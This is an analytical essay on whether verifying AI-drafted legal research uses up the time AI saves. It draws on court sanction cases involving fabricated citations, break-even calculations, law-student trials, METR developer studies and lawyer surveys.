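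Liu and colleagues give two more examples of lawyers who cited a lack of time. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in federal district court in Kansas, Sandeep Seth used ChatGPT to find case law while his mother and aunt were dying. In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), in federal district court in New Mexico, Felipe Millan said he "did not have the time to devote to the project" and paid a freelance lawyer to write the brief, which he filed without reading the cases it cited. It is not certain that the freelancer used AI. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer in a case about mass federal layoffs blamed "tight time constraints" for using Claude to draft a motion that contained false quotations.

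These lawyers were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them, so they had a reason to stress the pressure they were under. Lack of time is also a better excuse for skipping slow checks than quick ones. Reading twenty decisions takes days, but searching a decision for a quotation takes minutes, and Nardacci wrote that "even a cursory inquiry" would have exposed the false quotations. Lack of time is therefore a better explanation for why Desmarais asked a model to write the brief than for why he looked up none of the quotations.

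Seth, by contrast, said he had meant to check the citations, but either thought he already had or was too distracted to remember. He apparently had no record of what he had checked, and more time would not necessarily have fixed that. Neither he nor Desmarais asked for an extension.

### Asking a chatbot

Some lawyers use a chatbot to check AI-generated work. In *Mata*, Schwartz asked ChatGPT, which had invented the cases, whether *Varghese* was real and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the usual databases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer had ChatGPT improve his drafts and then ran them through other AI programs to look for errors. The briefs he filed still contained many fabricated quotations, and the court fined him $10,000.

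Asking a model to rate its confidence may not help either. John and colleagues gave three chatbots sixty problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI got nineteen wrong and gave all nineteen a 9 or 10, so a lawyer who checked only its lower-scored answers would have found none of its mistakes. ChatGPT gave scores that high to four of its seven wrong answers, and Perplexity to nine of its fourteen. The prompt told the models to answer as a senior judge, which may have made them sound surer than usual.

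### Checking only that the case exists

A lawyer might also look up every case, find that they are all real, and stop there. None of the lawyers in these cases described doing exactly that. The closest example is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), where the defendants pointed out invented citations, false quotations and false statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The correction fixed the misquotations by removing the quotation marks, but kept false claims about what the cases had decided.

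Four of the cases above show how much an existence check would miss.

| Case | Wrongly cited cases identified | Did not exist | Existed, but misquoted or misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Withers* | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| *Dehghani* | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| *Lexos* | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| *Kaur* | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Looking up all forty would have caught thirteen and missed twenty-seven. The true share missed is probably higher, because the *Withers* row includes only the cases the court could not find and omits what Ridgeway's later check found. In *Lexos*, one of the ten real cases also had the wrong reference, which comparing the name and number would have caught.

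The most serious error in *Lexos* could have passed both of those checks. Seth's brief cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* for the rule that a court may admit an expert's opinion even if it rests on a partly wrong reading of the patent. The case is real, but the appeals court upheld a decision to exclude expert testimony because the testimony rested on a wrong reading. Only someone who read the decision would have known that the brief had it almost backwards.

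### Relying on another signatory

Five lawyers signed the briefs in *Lexos*, and none of them checked the citations. Seth wrote the faulty passages and told nobody that he had used ChatGPT. The lead lawyer, Christopher Joe, never looked at either brief. Kenneth Kula, who had worked on a different filing, was on holiday abroad. Michael Doell, the most junior, added exhibit numbers and suggested fixes for typos, and nobody expected him to question a colleague with thirty years' experience.

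David Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas, did more than the others. He received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but he didn't look up any citations because none caught his attention. In an earlier draft, he had noticed an incomplete citation and corrected it. Reading this way catches careless typing, but a model's false quotations usually come with complete, tidy citations.

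Joe, Kula and Doell belonged to a firm that banned AI. Joe and Kula argued that they had no reason to suspect a problem because of the ban, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who had his own practice. The court fined Seth $5,000 and Joe and Kula $3,000 each. It also sanctioned Cooper but released Doell from further sanctions because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

Responsibility for checking can also become unclear when one lawyer hands work to another. In *Dehghani*, Millan said he had trusted the freelancer to do competent work, and the freelancer replied that Millan should have reviewed it before filing. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a new lawyer wrote a memorandum, and a senior lawyer in New York did not read the cases in it before asking local counsel to sign and file it. The senior lawyer later fired the new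 lawyer.

Courts differ on how far a late draft excuses the lawyer who signs it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in a brief filed the year before. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, was not sanctioned after saying that he had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. Cooper also received his drafts late, on the due date, and apologised, but the Kansas court sanctioned him.

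### What the court records leave out

Like Charlotin's database, these orders cover only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. Most research memos never go to a court, and a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no public record. Because the orders describe only failed checks, they can't show how often any kind of check fails.

Counting more filings with fabricated citations doesn't show how common they are without the total number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI. Liu and colleagues found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and Charlotin's database is larger still, but neither count comes with that total. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a million. The total is probably large. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 18% as containing AI-generated text in 2026,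 up from about 1% in 2023. But detectors make mistakes, and the complaint that opens a lawsuit usually cites fewer cases than a brief, so the total can't be worked out from this study.

Whether anyone notices an error depends partly on luck. In *Kaur*, the government pointed out two false quotations, and the judge found two more in the same brief. In *Lexos*, the other side listed the errors in a table, but the court did not learn of them until it turned to the motions several months later. If the parties had settled before then, the court would probably not have issued an order.

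The records probably also exaggerate how often lawyers check nothing, because invented cases are the easiest errors to notice. If a lawyer checks only that every case exists, a judge has to read the decisions to find the remaining errors, and may mistake those errors for ordinary bad argument.

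## Working out whether any time is left after checking

A lawyer saves time with AI only if prompting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the research by hand. The time with AI is a sum:

time with AI = prompting and reading + (number of citations × minutes to check each) + search for omissions + repair of errors found

In symbols, T = P + nc + S + R. The lawyer saves time when T is less than H, the time the same memo would take by hand. At the break-even point the two are equal, which happens when the number of citations is

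n = (H − P − S − R) ÷ c

The part in brackets is the time left for checking citations once everything else is done. Dividing it by the minutes per citation gives the number of citations that can be checked in that time.

A lawyer who skips the checks spends only P, but Liu and colleagues point out that the checking then falls to the opposing lawyers, the law clerks and the judge.

### An example with assumed figures

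Suppose a memo takes six hours by hand. With AI, prompting and reading take half an hour, checking takes 19 minutes per citation, and searching for omissions takes an hour. These figures leave out repair for now.

| Hours | 8 citations | 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking citations | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Search for omissions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total with AI | 4.0 | 7.8 |
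| By hand | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Using AI saves the lawyer two hours on the shorter list of citations but loses nearly two on the longer one. The lawyer breaks even at 14.2 citations, which is 270 minutes divided by 19 minutes per citation. Using AI therefore saves four minutes with 14 citations and loses a quarter of an hour with 15.

All of these figures are assumptions, including the 19 minutes, which comes from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. In it, Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski imagined a model doing ten hours' worth of research and returning 25 citations. They guessed that checking that all the cases exist and support the points they are cited for could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case. Embry's summary in Legal Tech Monitor's *Like Lawyers in Pompeii* (2025) gives eight hours for verifying what AI does in two. The total would then be ten hours,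 so AI would save no time.

The next table shows how far the break-even number moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even number if halved | Break-even number if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 6 hours | 4.7 | 33.2 |
| Checking one citation | 19 minutes | 28.4 | 7.1 |
| Search for omissions | 1 hour | 15.8 | 11.1 |
| Prompting and reading | 0.5 hours | 15.0 | 12.6 |

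In practice, the estimate of minutes per citation affects the break-even number most, because it could be wrong by much more than the estimate of how long the memo would take by hand. The same percentage error in the time by hand would change the result more, but a lawyer who has written similar memos can probably estimate that time fairly well, and an error of an hour changes the break-even number by only about three citations.

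*An Evaluation of the Application of a Computerized Citation-Checking System* (Sager, 1977) gives a lower limit on checking time, because nobody had to read the decisions. Federal court staff used a typewriter terminal to look up citations in a database by telephone, and checked only each case's name, year, page and later history. Sager put the time at about two and a half minutes per citation by hand and half a minute by computer, although the study's total times imply even less. At two and a half minutes each, the lawyer in the example could check 108 citations before losing time. At an hour each, which is possible for long decisions, the limit would be four.

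Look-ups have become easier since then. In March 2026, a federal appeals court told lawyers that checking citations and quotations is "easier now than ever" because they can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*). This shortens only the look-ups, which were already a small part of the 19 minutes.

A checker can also save time by reading only the decisions cited as direct support for a legal rule, about 70% of those cited by Verma's count. In a memo with twenty citations, the checker would read fourteen decisions and spend two and a half minutes on each of the other six. This would cut the total from 7.8 hours to 6.2, just short of breaking even. Deleting citations the memo does not need would save more time.

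The search for omissions is a small item in the table only because the example allows one hour for it. If Williams is right that a reviewer new to the field has to redo the research, the search could take most of the six hours. For the memo with eight citations, a three-hour search would be enough to eliminate the time saved.

The calculation also leaves out money. Sager found that the computer saved a law clerk two minutes per citation, worth about 26 cents at the time, but cost 57 cents to use.

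### Adding the repairs

A lawyer who cannot predict how long repairs will take can still work out how much repair time would use up the saving.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works this out for an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because AI was bad at it. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer, so AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

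The same division works for the memo with eight citations, which has 118 minutes to spare. At the 6.57% rate of invented and mismatched citations that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1, the memo would contain about half an error on average, so each repair could take almost four hours before it used up the time saved. If a third of the citations contained errors, roughly the share of legal claims that failed in the tests by Fan and colleagues, each repair could take only 44 minutes. Strictly, the lawyer should count only the errors that research by hand would not also have produced.

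Sometimes nothing in the AI's answer is worth repairing. In *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf describes asking Claude about a technical point on when people can sue American states. Claude told him that his view was wrong and cited five cases. He read all five and found that Claude had misread them. Westlaw's AI, Gemini and ChatGPT then gave him the right answer, but he had to read more cases to confirm it.

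*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, allows for such failures in its estimates of time saved. In its main scenario, an expert reviews the model's output, tries again if it is not good enough, and does the task by hand if no attempt succeeds. The lawyer in the example might make one attempt, spend the full four hours on it, and then either use the memo or start again by hand. In that case, using AI loses time overall if the lawyer has to discard more than about one memo in three. A lawyer who gives up after the first few bad citations loses less time.

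### Yuvaraj's paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that checking often uses up nearly everything AI saves. His argument is based on two claims about AI and one about lawyers.

He first claims that models lack contact with reality, because they learn patterns in text rather than the facts behind them. He also claims that they are opaque, because the user sees the question and the answer but not how the model got from one to the other. He concludes that lawyers, who owe duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead the court, must verify by hand whatever they use. According to Above the Law, he does not think automated checking removes this work, since the checking software may have the same flaws.

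Yuvaraj then defines the net value of AI as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification. The gain includes savings on time, salaries and other resources, and the cost includes checking that the output is accurate, complete and relevant. This is the same calculation as the one above if both are counted in hours. In the example, the gain is 5.5 hours, because the model replaces six hours of work with half an hour of prompting and reading. Verification takes 3.5 hours with eight citations and 7.3 hours with twenty.

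It is a paradox because, he writes, more efficiency brings a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify". He argues that as lawyers trust AI more, mistakes cost clients more, so checking becomes more important. He concludes that the net value will often be negligible.

Yuvaraj's argument is about what lawyers ought to do, and it contains no timing data. Its premises give good reasons to check, but they can't show how long checking takes. A check can also become more important without becoming slower. Looking up a case takes as long in a dispute over £500 as in one over £5 million, although a careful lawyer will probably read more in the second. Someone could accept all the premises, check every citation, and still save two hours on the memo with eight citations.

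Ramirez (2025) argues in *The paradox of the value of verification* that more complex tasks take more time and effort to verify. This is a better reason to think that checking time rises along with the time the model saves on research. Suppose that a harder question doubles both the time needed for research by hand and the minutes needed to check each citation. The break-even number then rises only from 14 to 16, so giving the model harder work leaves room for few extra citations. If only the time by hand doubles, the number rises to 33. Whether the paradox holds therefore depends on how quickly checking slows down as questions get harder, which Yuvaraj's argument can't establish.

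His argument relies on hallucination rates from early 2024, but it could still hold for better models. If a lawyer has to check every citation, checking twenty takes about as long when one is wrong as when none are. With fewer errors the lawyer has less to fix, but checking takes less time only if the lawyer can safely check less. The American Bar Association's opinion allows less checking when earlier testing justifies it.

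Yuvaraj is more cautious in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, a commentary for general readers, calling the paradox a "hypothesis" and saying that lawyers need not avoid AI altogether. The commentary applies the paradox to research, drafting and document review.

### The reply on Slaw

The most detailed reply, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so AI creates no new duty. It also says that editing and verifying a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways.

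LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) also says lawyers should read "every cited source" before filing a brief, whether or not they used AI. On this view, much of the 19 minutes should not be counted as time added by AI.

A British lawyer with more than thirty years in practice disagreed in a comment under the Slaw article, saying it was obvious that AI's cases take longer to verify because someone can spend a long time looking for a case that does not exist. Dorf, who is also sceptical of the time savings, finds invented cases "incredibly easy to spot" for anyone who looks up every citation. Even if each invented case took half an hour to check, a memo with twenty citations would lose only about 40 minutes at GPT-5.1's rate. The commenter's other objections seem stronger. One is that checking for what the AI left out matters as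 much as checking what it included. Another is that lawyers seldom start with a blank page, which would make doing the work by hand faster than it looks. If reusing old documents cuts that time from six hours to four, the break-even number falls to seven.

Slaw also criticizes Yuvaraj for giving only one paragraph of a 28-page paper to transactional and in-house lawyers, who may never deal with a court. The commenter answers that the paper is about research, but Yuvaraj's own commentary extends the claim to drafting and document review, so the criticism is fair. A first draft of a contract may contain no case citations, and the checker compares it with the client's instructions instead. We can't tell from the memo example whether that takes long. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) allows for such differences in its reading of the paradox, in which checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks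 and a lot for core legal work.

### Counting only the extra reading

The example is weak in light of Slaw's argument because it compares a thoroughly checked AI memo with one written without AI by a lawyer who skipped much of the reading. Reading and checking twenty decisions at 19 minutes each takes more than six hours, so a lawyer working without AI could hardly have read them all with similar care and still finished the memo in six hours.

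For a fairer comparison, suppose that someone researching by hand reads each case for 14 minutes, and that checking an AI citation takes those 14 minutes plus five more to look up the reference and compare the memo's wording with the case. If the memo with eight citations again takes six hours by hand, about 1.9 of those hours are reading and the other 4.1 are searching, thinking and writing. AI still saves two hours on this memo, because the six hours already included the reading.

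For twenty citations, reading twelve more cases brings the time by hand to 8.8 hours, even if finding them takes no time, compared with 7.8 hours with AI. AI now saves an hour instead of adding nearly two, and the break-even number rises from 14 to 31 citations.

But the same article says that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on. They reuse citations from old documents or read only the headnote, a short summary printed above the decision. Suppose such a lawyer spends four minutes per case when working by hand, and the memo with eight citations still takes six hours. Then 15 of the 19 minutes are extra. With twenty citations, the memo takes 6.8 hours by hand and 7.8 with AI. The break-even number falls back to 15, close to its original value.

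This complicates Slaw's argument, because the less lawyers read now, the more time they lose by checking AI properly. It also complicates Yuvaraj's, because some of that time goes to reading the lawyer should have been doing all along. A memo written without AI is faster partly because the lawyer skips some of that reading, which makes the memo less reliable.

Dorf's objection applies even to lawyers who read everything. He says a competent lawyer also checks a brief written without AI, but this is "a shorter process" because people who write their own briefs may get a page number wrong but don't often get a holding wrong. Sager's study gives this only limited support. Court staff using the terminal found problems in about 7% of the citations they checked, mostly missing or incorrect later history, wrong pages and misspellings. The system could not detect misdescribed holdings, so the study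 can't show how rare those errors were.

When a model misdescribes a holding, the lawyer may read a whole case that turns out to be useless. Someone researching by hand also opens useless cases, but the 4.1 hours of searching, thinking and writing already include those. In the version of the example most favourable to AI, where the lawyer reads each case for 14 minutes anyway, using AI saves 58 minutes on the memo with twenty citations. If four of the twenty cases were useless, reading them would take 56 of those minutes, and replacing them would take more time.

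## Measured and reported time savings

The memo example shows how checking could use up the time that AI saves, but most of its times are assumed. Researchers have timed people, mostly law students, doing legal work with and without AI. In three trials that randomly assigned who could use AI on which task, students generally worked faster with it. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, helped run all three. A lawyer who has to stand behind the result mainly needs to know how much checking the measured times include.

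### Minutes saved with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the earliest of the trials in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They aimed to recruit sixty Minnesota law students, and fifty-nine finished. Each student did four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without AI. Beforehand, the students watched about two hours of training videos, which included instructions to think about an assignment themselves before asking the model. The students recorded their own time, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

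| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

All four time savings were larger than chance would usually produce, but grades clearly improved only on the contract task. The four tasks together took about 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 hours with it, a saving of 19%.

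The client memo is the task most like a research memo, and GPT-4 helped least with it. The students had to advise a client on whether a product containing an allergen needed a warning label. Using GPT-4 saved them 29 minutes out of about four hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 53 minutes. The researchers gave them the four cases they needed, so they didn't have to search for authorities or check whether a case existed. Only the handbook task required research, into federal and Minnesota law on breaks for employees to pump breast milk. It took about half an hour and produced one page. The trial therefore provides little evidence about finding and checking case law.

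The students were told to imagine a client who wanted to keep the fee low, and to stop when they "would feel comfortable submitting your work product to a supervising attorney". The measured time therefore included any checking the students did before stopping, but not the supervisor's checking. A supervisor would also review a memo written without AI, so only the extra review time caused by GPT-4 would reduce the savings. Seven extra minutes on each of the four cases would cancel nearly all of the 29 minutes saved on the client memo. The grades can't show how much extra time to expect, because a memo that misstates one holding may earn the same grade as one that is accurate but badly organised.

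Choi and colleagues argue that their results are almost certainly a lower limit on the time AI can save, because tools keep improving and lawyers will have more practice with them than the students had. That is reasonable for drafting but less certain for the whole job, which includes the supervisor's work. The time limits may also have hidden part of the saving. Students had at most five hours for the client memo, and those without GPT-4 averaged just over four, so some probably ran out of time and handed in unfinished work.

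### Why a productivity gain is not time saved

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The 127 participants came from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan and did six assignments in late 2024, two with each tool and two with neither. The main reported result was a productivity gain of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments.

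A reader could easily take a gain of 100% to mean that the work took half as long. But the trial's registration, Barry and colleagues' *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as a quality score divided by minutes:

productivity = quality score ÷ minutes taken

Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the quality score is the average of the five. A student who produces a clearer letter therefore counts as more productive even if the letter takes just as long to write.

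LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports time savings separately from productivity gains, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. On five of the six assignments, students took 14% to 37% less time with Vincent and 12% to 28% less with o1-preview. In that version, productivity gains were 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

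Better quality explains only part of the difference between the two sets of figures. The largest improvement in quality with o1-preview was 28%, as was the largest time saving. Even if both had occurred on the same assignment, productivity would have risen by 78% (1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78) rather than 140%.

The rest probably comes from averaging. Suppose two students each score 5 points in 100 minutes without AI, or 0.05 points per minute. With AI they still score 5, but one takes 100 minutes and the other takes 25. Their average time falls by 37.5%. They now score 0.05 and 0.20 points per minute, an average of 0.125, so average productivity rises by 150%. If the researchers averaged individual ratios in this way, a few very fast students could raise the result a lot. Some of the fastest may have been those who checked least, which would lower their scores only if a grader noticed an error.

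Accuracy makes up one fifth of the quality score, although a single false holding can make a memo unusable. According to LawNext, the improvements were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The one exception was o1-preview, which made work more accurate when an assignment focused on a single document that the researchers supplied.

The researchers also counted hallucinations in the finished work and found eleven in assignments done with o1-preview and three in those done with Vincent. According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. If every student finished all six assignments, each tool was used on about 254 pieces of work, which would mean one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent.

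These rates are low, but they cover only errors that remained after the students had finished. A supervisor would have to check all 254 pieces to find the eleven, and the students' reported times do not include that work. The students reported one total time per assignment, so the figures also don't show how long they spent on their own checks.

Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial. Schwarcz and colleagues state that OpenAI and vLex, the company behind Vincent, gave the students free access but did not fund the project.

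### A trial in which students had to check

In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, which reports a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. The students read five sources on an obscure subject, restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale, and wrote a memo explaining the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI.

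In the American Arbitration Association podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explained that students in the AI group were to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, then read the sources themselves and check Gemini's answer against them. They had 75 minutes for all of this, the same as the other group. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the AI group's memos were 50% to 70% better and that the group finished sooner.

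This is the best evidence from the three trials that some of the time saved can remain after checking. But the checking was easier than in practice, because all five sources were real and the students already had them. They did not have to look up citations, use a citator or search for a missing case. Some students may also not have checked carefully, although they were told to check. In the memo example, their task corresponds to reading the decisions and comparing them with the text, without the separate hour spent searching for omissions.

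Next, both groups answered six multiple-choice questions and wrote a second memo, applying the rule to a client's problem without AI. The AI group wrote better second memos, though the researchers had expected it to understand the law less well and so do worse. This matters for checking because a reviewer who understands the rule is more likely to notice when a draft gets it wrong.

Schwarcz attributes the result to a better understanding of the rule, and the researchers partly tested this explanation. When they accounted for scores on the first memo, the AI group's advantage on the second disappeared. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a review by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper. The AI group may therefore have done better partly because it had better notes.

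In the last twenty minutes, everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo. Weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones often became slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired after nearly three hours, short of time and too willing to accept Gemini's changes, some of which made precise wording vaguer. He calls this speculation, and the trial can't confirm it because no group revised without AI. Luck could also explain part of the pattern, since a memo that scored high because the grader was generous would tend to score lower the next time even if unchanged.

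Schwarcz's explanation is still plausible enough to act on. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, he advises lawyers to limit their use of AI when they are tired or close to a deadline. Asking a model to polish a memo after checking it also adds time, because the lawyer has to recheck every sentence the model changed.

### From students to practising lawyers

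The participants in all three trials were students or recent graduates. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, reports an experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting by AI cut the time they needed for a task by 30%. It is hard to predict whether practising lawyers would save more or less time. A specialist already knows the leading cases, so research by hand takes less time and there is less to save, but a specialist can also check a draft faster and may notice at once that a holding is wrong.

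The students also had less reason than lawyers to check slowly. A fake citation might have lost them a few points, whereas a lawyer can be fined or removed from a case. But many of the lawyers in the court cases checked nothing, even though they faced those penalties.

Lawyers who bill by the hour record how they spend their day, so their timesheets could in principle show how much time AI saves. Clio, which sells software for running law firms, reports that the average lawyer recorded 28% of the working day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025, and it projects 42% for 2026. The projected rise from 2025 to 2026 is about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day.

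These figures measure how much of the day lawyers bill, not how long a memo takes. Suppose a lawyer used to spend six hours writing a memo and now spends half an hour prompting and five and a half hours checking. The billable time is the same, because the American Bar Association allows lawyers to charge for reviewing a draft. Clio also reports that firms using its AI record 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms, but firms that buy AI may be growing faster for other reasons. To measure the saving, a firm would need to record drafting and checking time separately for similar memos written with and without AI.

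### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Without such records, most lawyers can only estimate how much time they save. The clearest evidence on how accurate people's estimates are comes from software development. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

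METR (2026) found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, believing that AI had made them roughly 20% faster.

METR no longer thinks the 19% slowdown describes current tools, though people still quote it as if it does. In August 2025, METR started a new experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include no change.

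METR also thinks these estimates are too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, the kind on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. It concludes that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

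Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers to estimate how much AI sped up their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI to do things quickly that they would otherwise not have bothered to do. A lawyer might ask AI for a ten-page memo on a side issue and count the two days it would have taken by hand as time saved, although no client would have paid for that work.

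Even the lower answers may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR is inclined to think its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but it has not tested this. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

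The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about legal research. It comes from early 2025 and from programming, where developers can often run the code to see whether it works, a test lawyers don't have for the holdings in a memo.

The error in self-assessment probably carries over to lawyers. To say how much time AI saved on a memo, a lawyer has to guess how long the memo would have taken by hand, as the developers did with their own tasks. The students in the GPT-4 trial correctly ranked the four tasks by how much the model had helped. But Choi and colleagues asked them to rate the help on a five-point scale, not to estimate minutes, so the ratings don't show whether the students would have overestimated their time savings.

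METR's difficulties would also affect a trial with lawyers. Associates who rely on AI might not agree to write half their memos by hand, or might submit only the easy ones to the trial. Some developers in METR's study found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. A lawyer who answers emails while a research agent reads cases would have the same problem.

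### What lawyers report

Surveys of lawyers mostly collect self-reported estimates of time saved. In a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, 38% of those who used generative AI said it saved them one to five hours a week, and another 14% said six to ten (Above the Law, 2026). In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Lawyer Survey Report* (2026), 62% reported saving 6% to 20% of their week, which is 2.4 to 8 hours of a 40-hour week. Both companies sell software to lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), based on answers from more than 700 lawyers, concludes that AI is "not an efficiency bombshell".

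Lawyers' time savings from AI don't seem very different from those of other office workers. *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026), an article on the news site Artificial Lawyer, covers a survey of 25,000 British employees by the accounting firm Deloitte. In finance, banking and insurance, 10% said they saved more than five hours a week, while over a third used AI but saved no time. Artificial Lawyer expects law to benefit more because legal work is mostly reading and writing text, but it offers no timings to support this.

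The surveys of lawyers don't show whether respondents subtracted checking time from the savings they reported. Some surveys outside law measure checking time separately. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, the software company Foxit found that executives thought AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes.

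Those sums are correct only if the hours saved were reported before subtracting checking time. Someone who says "AI saves me about four hours" may have already allowed for the checking, and subtracting it again would then count it twice. Another company, Workday, estimates that correcting and rewriting poor output uses up 37% of the time saved. All of these numbers are people's own estimates, so they may contain the same kind of error that METR found.

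Asking people about their working hours involves less guesswork than asking how much time AI saves them, because they don't have to imagine how long a task would have taken without it. Artificial Lawyer's *Using AI Means You Work the Same, or Longer* (2026) surveyed 240 people, mainly lawyers and people in legal technology, about how their hours compared with those before they used AI. Of these, 7% said they worked less, 50% about the same and 42% more.

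These answers don't contradict the reported savings, because a lawyer can finish each memo sooner and take on more memos. Richard Tromans, who runs the site, thinks this is the main reason, since greater efficiency creates more legal work. He also mentions growth in regulation and trade, and the billable hour, which gives lawyers in firms little reason to go home early. He says senior people are "certainly" spending more time checking their juniors' work, but doubts that this is the main cause. The survey didn't test these explanations, and any of them could produce the same answers. In *The AI Law Professor* (2026), Tom Martin similarly calls the promise that AI will free up lawyers' time largely wrong.

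### Why checking time is easy to forget

A lawyer may also overestimate the time saved because faster drafting is easier to notice than time spent checking. A draft that once took most of a day now appears in minutes. The checking is spread over tasks that each feel small, such as opening a decision before lunch, looking for a quotation between two calls, and fixing a page number the next morning.

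In the memo example with twenty citations, the lawyer notices saving 5.5 hours at the start but then spends 7.3 hours checking, for a net loss of nearly two hours. A lawyer who remembered only half of the checking would think the memo had saved nearly two hours. With eight citations, the same lawyer would remember a real saving of two hours as almost four.

Someone else may also do some of the checking. An associate who finishes a memo three hours sooner can truthfully report saving three hours, even if a partner then spends four hours more than usual checking it. A survey would record the associate's saved time and the partner's extra time without connecting them.

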